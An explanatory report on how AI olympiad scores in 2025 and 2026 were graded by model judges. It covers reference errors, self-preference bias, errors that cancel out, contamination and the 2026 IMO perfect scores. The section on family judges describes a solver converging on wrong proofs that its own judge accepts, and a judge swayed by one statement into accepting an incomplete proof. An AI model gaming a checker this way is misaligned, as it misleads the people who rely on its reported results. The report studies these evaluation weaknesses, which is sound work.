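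The official solution instead has (3t²/2a⁴)√(σ³/(ρ³g)), which must be wrong because it is a pure number and the answer should be a length. The official numerical value is correct, though, so a judge who compared formulas instead of numbers would reject a correct solution.

These errors affect only a few marks, so they can explain little of the 3.7 points that Deep Think lost. They matter more because judge models differ in how they handle a wrong official solution. Some follow it, and others rely on their own knowledge.

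In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told thirteen models to mark by the reference they were given. Accuracy here means how often a model's marking followed that reference. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge should normally follow the reference, but one that does would also enforce the reversed axis. The tests didn't include a Gemini model.

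*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same weakness with real reference answers. It examined 26 answers that people considered factually correct but the references did not cover. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

### Right totals from wrong marks

Huang objects to a rule in the earlier automatic tests of the physics paper. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each answer once by its final result and once by the steps in the official marking scheme, and kept the higher score. A correct final result therefore earned full marks whatever the reasoning. This inflates the score if a model reaches right answers by wrong arguments, as the August 2025 version of Deep Think did in four of its ten attempts at the snail problem. The risk is probably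 smaller in physics, where a long formula is hard to guess, than in a problem like the snail one, where the answer is 3.

Yu and colleagues also compared their judge with a human expert on one attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2024 physics paper. These are the marks for the steps:

| Part of the paper | Human expert | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
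| 2A | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| 2B | 4.3 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | −0.2 |

The totals almost match only because the errors cancel. Ignoring their signs, the six differences add up to 3.8 points. This judge could be trusted on how well the model did on the whole paper, but not on whether the model had solved part 1B.

The score also depends on the judge. GPT-4o gave the same script 18.9 points, almost six too few, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 18.8 when grading only the final results. Google DeepMind writes that its judge evaluated "answer correctness" against canonical solutions, but doesn't say whether the judge gave partial credit. If it gave none, Deep Think's 26.3 could be too low.

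Models are much better at checking a final result than at checking an argument. In tests by Luong and colleagues, an automatic marker agreed with human experts on 791 of 800 short answers to olympiad problems. In their harder test, a judge has to label each of 1,000 proofs as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four groups are roughly equal in size, so guessing would get about 25% right. Without a reference solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.3%, the July 2025 version of Deep Think 50.2%, and OpenAI's o3, the best judge, 54.0%.

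A reference solution and marking guidelines help, but not enough to make single marks reliable. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 59.4% with both. It gave a 6 or a 7 to 31.7% of the proofs that people had given 5 points or fewer. Dang and colleagues' stricter judge cut this to 17.2%, but it also raised the share of good proofs marked down from 6.2% to 26.1%.

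Luong and colleagues report that their automatic marker often misses plausible-looking errors, some of them simple. In one proof of an inequality, for example, the model showed that A is at least B and that A is at least C, then wrongly concluded that B is at least C. The marker can also be too harsh on correct solutions that take an unusual route.

The same marker's average scores still correlate strongly with those of human experts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant bias. A judge that added one point to every proof would still rank the models perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but would award too many gold medals.

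Models have the most trouble awarding partial credit. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark several hundred AI-written solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and the US olympiad. It could tell complete proofs from the rest, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points out of 7, even for solutions that deserved none. On average it was off by 2.3 points. Giving it a similar reference solution barely changed this. The error fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 points only when the model also turned the reference into a detailed marking scheme.

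That finding is encouraging for physics and chemistry, where the olympiads had already written detailed marking schemes. Checking whether a solution contains a particular formula is easier than deciding how many points half a proof deserves. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether its judge used the schemes or only the solutions.

### When the judge belongs to the family

Google's judge graded two Gemini systems and their competitors. Many models grade their own answers too generously, sometimes even on objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by the rate at which it did so for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

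On the coding tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so this was a strong bias in a small number of errors. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, had much lower ratios, from 0.97 to 1.54 across three benchmarks. Pombal and colleagues didn't test Gemini. In a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, favouritism shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points.

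*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges seem to prefer answers like those they would write themselves, whether or not they know where an answer came from.

High marks from a related model do not prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a fair test has to compare its marks with independent ones. On the physics paper, marked out of 30, Deep Think scored 5.1 points more than GPT-5.2. A bias of 4 points in 100 would account for 1.2 of these, and the medical benchmark's worst case would account for only 3. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.7 points more than GPT-5.2, and bias could have produced that lead.

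Replacing Gemini with a panel of models would be only a partial fix. Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes reduced the bias without removing it. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 84 cases in which a specialised judge called Jev was confident and wrong. The median verdict of three language models, including one Gemini model, was the same wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

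A related problem arises when a solver repeatedly revises its work to satisfy a judge and converges on a wrong solution that both accept. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well". Their example comes from Huang and Yang's pipeline. Its own judge accepted its proofs for 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, but human experts gave the pipeline only about a quarter of the marks.

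One of the accepted solutions claimed to prove only two partial results and included a statement that the last step was missing. Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline's judge on it twenty more times, and the judge accepted it six times. When they deleted that statement and changed nothing else, the judge rejected the solution all twenty times. Apparently the statement led the judge to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether they solved the whole problem.

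Deep Think also compares and combines its own attempts before it answers, so a Gemini model has already judged its final answers to be good. A Gemini judge without other information might accept a wrong answer for the same reasons. Google's judge had the canonical solutions, so it was much less likely to accept a wrong number or formula. The risk is greater for explanations, such as answers to the chemistry questions on how a reaction proceeds.

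### What the experts' confirmation adds

Google's experts confirmed a gold-medal level, which is much easier to establish than an exact score because both results are far above any reasonable gold line. Even by the stricter line for theory alone, the physics result would miss gold only if Gemini had given Deep Think 5.5 points too many. In chemistry the margin is 6.7 points out of 60. A poor judge can make errors that large, as GPT-4o's marks show, but an expert reading the answers would probably notice that a sixth of the physics marks were undeserved.

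The expert confirmation is weaker evidence for the exact scores. An expert can agree that a script deserves gold without agreeing on every tenth of a point, and Google DeepMind reports no separate expert total. It also mentions no such check for the competing models, whose scores depend on the Gemini judge alone. The gold-medal claim is therefore better supported than the ranking of the models below Deep Think.

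### Could the model have seen the questions?

All three olympiads took place in July 2025, six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated knowledge cutoff. The model could still have seen the problems in training because, as Huang points out, developers can add newer problems in post-training.

Pre-training is so expensive that developers often build several releases on one pre-trained model and post-train each one separately. The stated cutoff can therefore stay the same while the post-training data gets newer, and Huang sees nothing unethical in this. Recent olympiad problems with full solutions are the kind of material that post-training needs.

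By February, the IMO solutions were already online, and MathArena had published AI-written answers with human marks and explanations. The chemistry olympiad had posted its marking scheme on its website. The official physics solutions were on an unofficial site, where several research groups had found them. Google could therefore have trained on the exams, deliberately or by accident, but none of this shows that it did.

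The model could also have found the olympiad answers online if it had web search. When Google DeepMind let the model search the web for Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions from many fields, it blocked websites that might contain the answers. It describes no such precaution for the olympiads, perhaps because the model had no search tool there.

The marks that Deep Think lost in mathematics are only weak evidence against memorisation. They rule out perfect recall, but a model trained on the solutions could remember parts of them, such as the answer to one problem and the main idea of another, which might raise its score from, say, 70% to 81.5%.

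Changing the problems is a better test. Luong and colleagues altered 400 older olympiad problems by rewording them, changing numbers or adding irrelevant details, then compared scores on the original and altered versions. Five models lost between 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points. Some of this loss probably came from the added difficulty, so familiarity with the originals raised scores by a few points at most. However, those models were older than Deep Think, and the problems needed only short answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Deep Think on the 2025 olympiad papers.

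Huang's drafts also suggest that the agent was working the problems out, though possibly with some help from memory. It got a sign wrong in a quarter of its attempts and used methods very different from the official ones on some sub-problems, which would not be expected of a model reciting the official physics solution. When asked to look for mistakes in the official material, it found three.

The best evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can't have been trained on the exams because Google released it before July 2025. It scored 21.4 points in physics and about 76% in chemistry with the official weights, already above the stricter gold lines. In mathematics, the July 2025 version of Deep Think reached the gold line when the problems were only days old. So even if contamination accounted for all of Deep Think's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in physics and chemistry, its scores there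 would still be at gold level. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is real. The 2025 paper alone can't show how much of the 4.9-point improvement in physics a newer and better model would have achieved on questions that weren't in its training data.

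## July to December 2026: perfect scores at the next mathematical olympiad

The problems at a new olympiad can't be in the training data of existing models, which avoids the doubts about contamination raised by the 2025 papers. The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, with papers on 15 and 16 July. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models had scored all 42 points, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. In July 2025, when coordinators first officially marked AI answers, no AI system scored more than 35.

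### Two perfect scores under official grading

Huawei's system is called Celia. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network known in English as RedNote, entered for the first time with dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was still in beta and was the lightest of three in its family. The company said it would release the model openly "in the near future".

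The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the answers.

Seven of the 666 students also scored 42, including two on the US team, which came second. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's results, those two were the only members of the US team to solve problem 3 completely, while four of the six solved problem 6. The gold cutoff was 29 points, six lower than in 2025, which suggests that the paper was harder overall. Perfect scores were about as rare among students as the year before, when five of 630 achieved one. An easier paper is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in the best AI score from 35 to 42.

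Whitwam reported after the 2025 contest that Google planned to return in 2026 in search of a perfect score. Google doesn't appear to have published a result for the 2026 problems, and it is unclear whether it entered. Several tests on these problems used its Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underlying the February version of Deep Think, but only to judge other models' proofs.

### Thirty points from an open model

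The chip maker NVIDIA entered a weaker system but explained far more about it than Google did about Deep Think. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The system worked in ordinary mathematical prose, without tools or internet access. Official graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

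The team started from the general model and trained two specialists. For the first, another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote and checked proofs for about 16,000 olympiad-style problems. The team turned its output into 414,890 training examples, more than two thirds of which showed how to judge a proof or how to assess an existing judgement of one. The team trained the second specialist by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. A model learns little from this kind of training on problems it always or never solves.

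During the contest, the three models worked on each problem together:

1. Each model wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which made 384 proofs in all. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for a counterexample.
2. Each specialist judged every proof eight times and wrote criticisms. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts called it complete and correct.
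3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, attached the criticisms and asked each model for four revisions of each. This produced up to 192 new proofs for the next round, and the search could last eight rounds.
4. All three models then marked the finalists from 0 to 7, sixteen times each, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

The Nemotron run used about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, equivalent to more than 500 chips running throughout both four-and-a-half-hour sessions. The time limit therefore hardly restricted the total amount of computing. Most of it turned out to be unnecessary, because the system had chosen each of its six final answers within 100 minutes of the start of the session and found nothing better before the deadline.

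It solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely but got only one point on each of the other two. The four complete solutions were worth 28 points, so it would not have won gold without the partial credit.

### What the extra attempts were worth

Moshkov and colleagues tested the parts of their design on 30 other problems, 20 of which they had commissioned for the purpose. Three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) marked the proofs out of a possible 210 points. These are some of the results for first-round proofs, before any revision:

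| First-round proofs per problem | Words and word fragments generated | Marks out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement-learning specialist | 0.76 billion | 135 |
| 256 from the same specialist | 1.59 billion | 139 |
| 128 from that specialist and 64 from the other | 1.55 billion | 159 |

Doubling one model's attempts gained four marks, while putting the same effort into a second specialist model gained 24, because the second could solve problems that the first could not.

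The acceptance rule was deliberately strict because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, whereas a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or the system can still submit it at the end. On a sample of 300 difficult proofs, the rule rejected 81% of those that the outside models considered correct, but accepted only 1% of the incorrect ones. Accepting proofs with 14 favourable verdicts out of 16 would have raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%.

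One of the 25 proofs that passed deserved no marks. It assumed a symmetry that the problem didn't have, and a counterexample refuted its answer. The two specialists had given it full marks in all 16 verdicts, and the general model later gave it full marks in eight more.

The judges also made a shared mistake in the contest. When time ran out, the system's own verdicts implied a total of about 32 points, and the three outside models that marked the proofs afterward also gave about 32. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference was on problems 3 and 6, where the models gave too much credit for unfinished proofs.

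The team let the search continue after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a better attempt at problem 6. A panel of mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave this attempt four points, which would have raised the total to 33. The attempt at problem 3 did not improve.

### Twenty-four proofs out of twenty-four

Several people tested other models on the 2026 problems outside the official procedure. The most careful of these tests is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company published on 24 July, eight days after the second paper. The model's knowledge cutoff was May 2026, and Anthropic hardly had time to train it on the solutions before its release.

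The design resembles Google's test in February. Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, without tools or a program to organise its work. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and two earlier Claude models) marked them using a scheme that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three models marked it correct, and all 24 solutions met that standard. Human experts then marked the first solution to each problem and gave each one 7 out of 7, for a total of 42.

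Anthropic had specified in advance which solutions the experts would read, so it could not pick the best ones. The human marks establish one perfect script, and the evidence for the other 18 proofs comes only from the model judges. Two of the three judges were from the same family as Opus 5, but Gemini could veto any proof they favoured. One solution also had a small advantage over a student's, because Opus 5 reached its output limit of 256,000 tokens and Anthropic let it try again, set to think less.

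Deep Think's four runs in February had earned 137 of 168 possible points on problems that had been public for months. Opus 5 earned all 168 on new problems, if each proof the judges accepted deserved seven points. A model with a 90% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt would get 24 out of 24 only about 8% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent, so Opus 5's true success rate on these problems was probably higher than 90%.

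Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported the same perfect score for four more systems. He gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math, and to Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. AFP doesn't say how he had the answers marked.

### Gold for twelve cents

Cline, which makes a coding tool, wanted to find the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives the results for eight models, with the price of each model's best run:

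| Model | Problems 1 to 6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
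| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

The median student also scored 16. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The judges had reference solutions and a marking scheme. The models being tested could not use the internet, and their only tool was for submitting an answer.

These scores are more generous than a contest would allow because Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem. A total may therefore combine answers from different attempts. The prices cover only one run.

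This makes little difference to the conclusion for the top models. GPT-5.6 Sol completely solved all six problems, and Cline cites other groups that got the same total. Kimi K3's score is less certain, since it got 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. Chance, the instructions each tester gave and the marking could all have contributed to the gap.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's twelve-cent gold is doubtful. The model fully solved only three problems, worth 21 points, and got its other nine points as partial credit for problems 2, 3 and 6. With two points fewer, it would have missed gold. Model judges tend to overrate unfinished proofs, as they did in the Nemotron run. If official graders had given DeepSeek's three incomplete answers one point each, as they did for Nemotron's two, its total would have been 24, five short of gold.

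Still, three complete proofs for twelve cents is a striking result for a model that Cline says had no special olympiad training. A year earlier, ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 13 points on the IMO.

### Beyond the olympiad

"The frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math," Das wrote after his test. Several models now score at or near the maximum of 42 points, so the contest can no longer show which of them is best. It also measures a limited kind of ability, because every problem has a solution that its setters already know and that a good student has a chance of finding in four and a half hours. By the time Cline ran its test, AI models had also solved many of the open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, for which no marking scheme existed.
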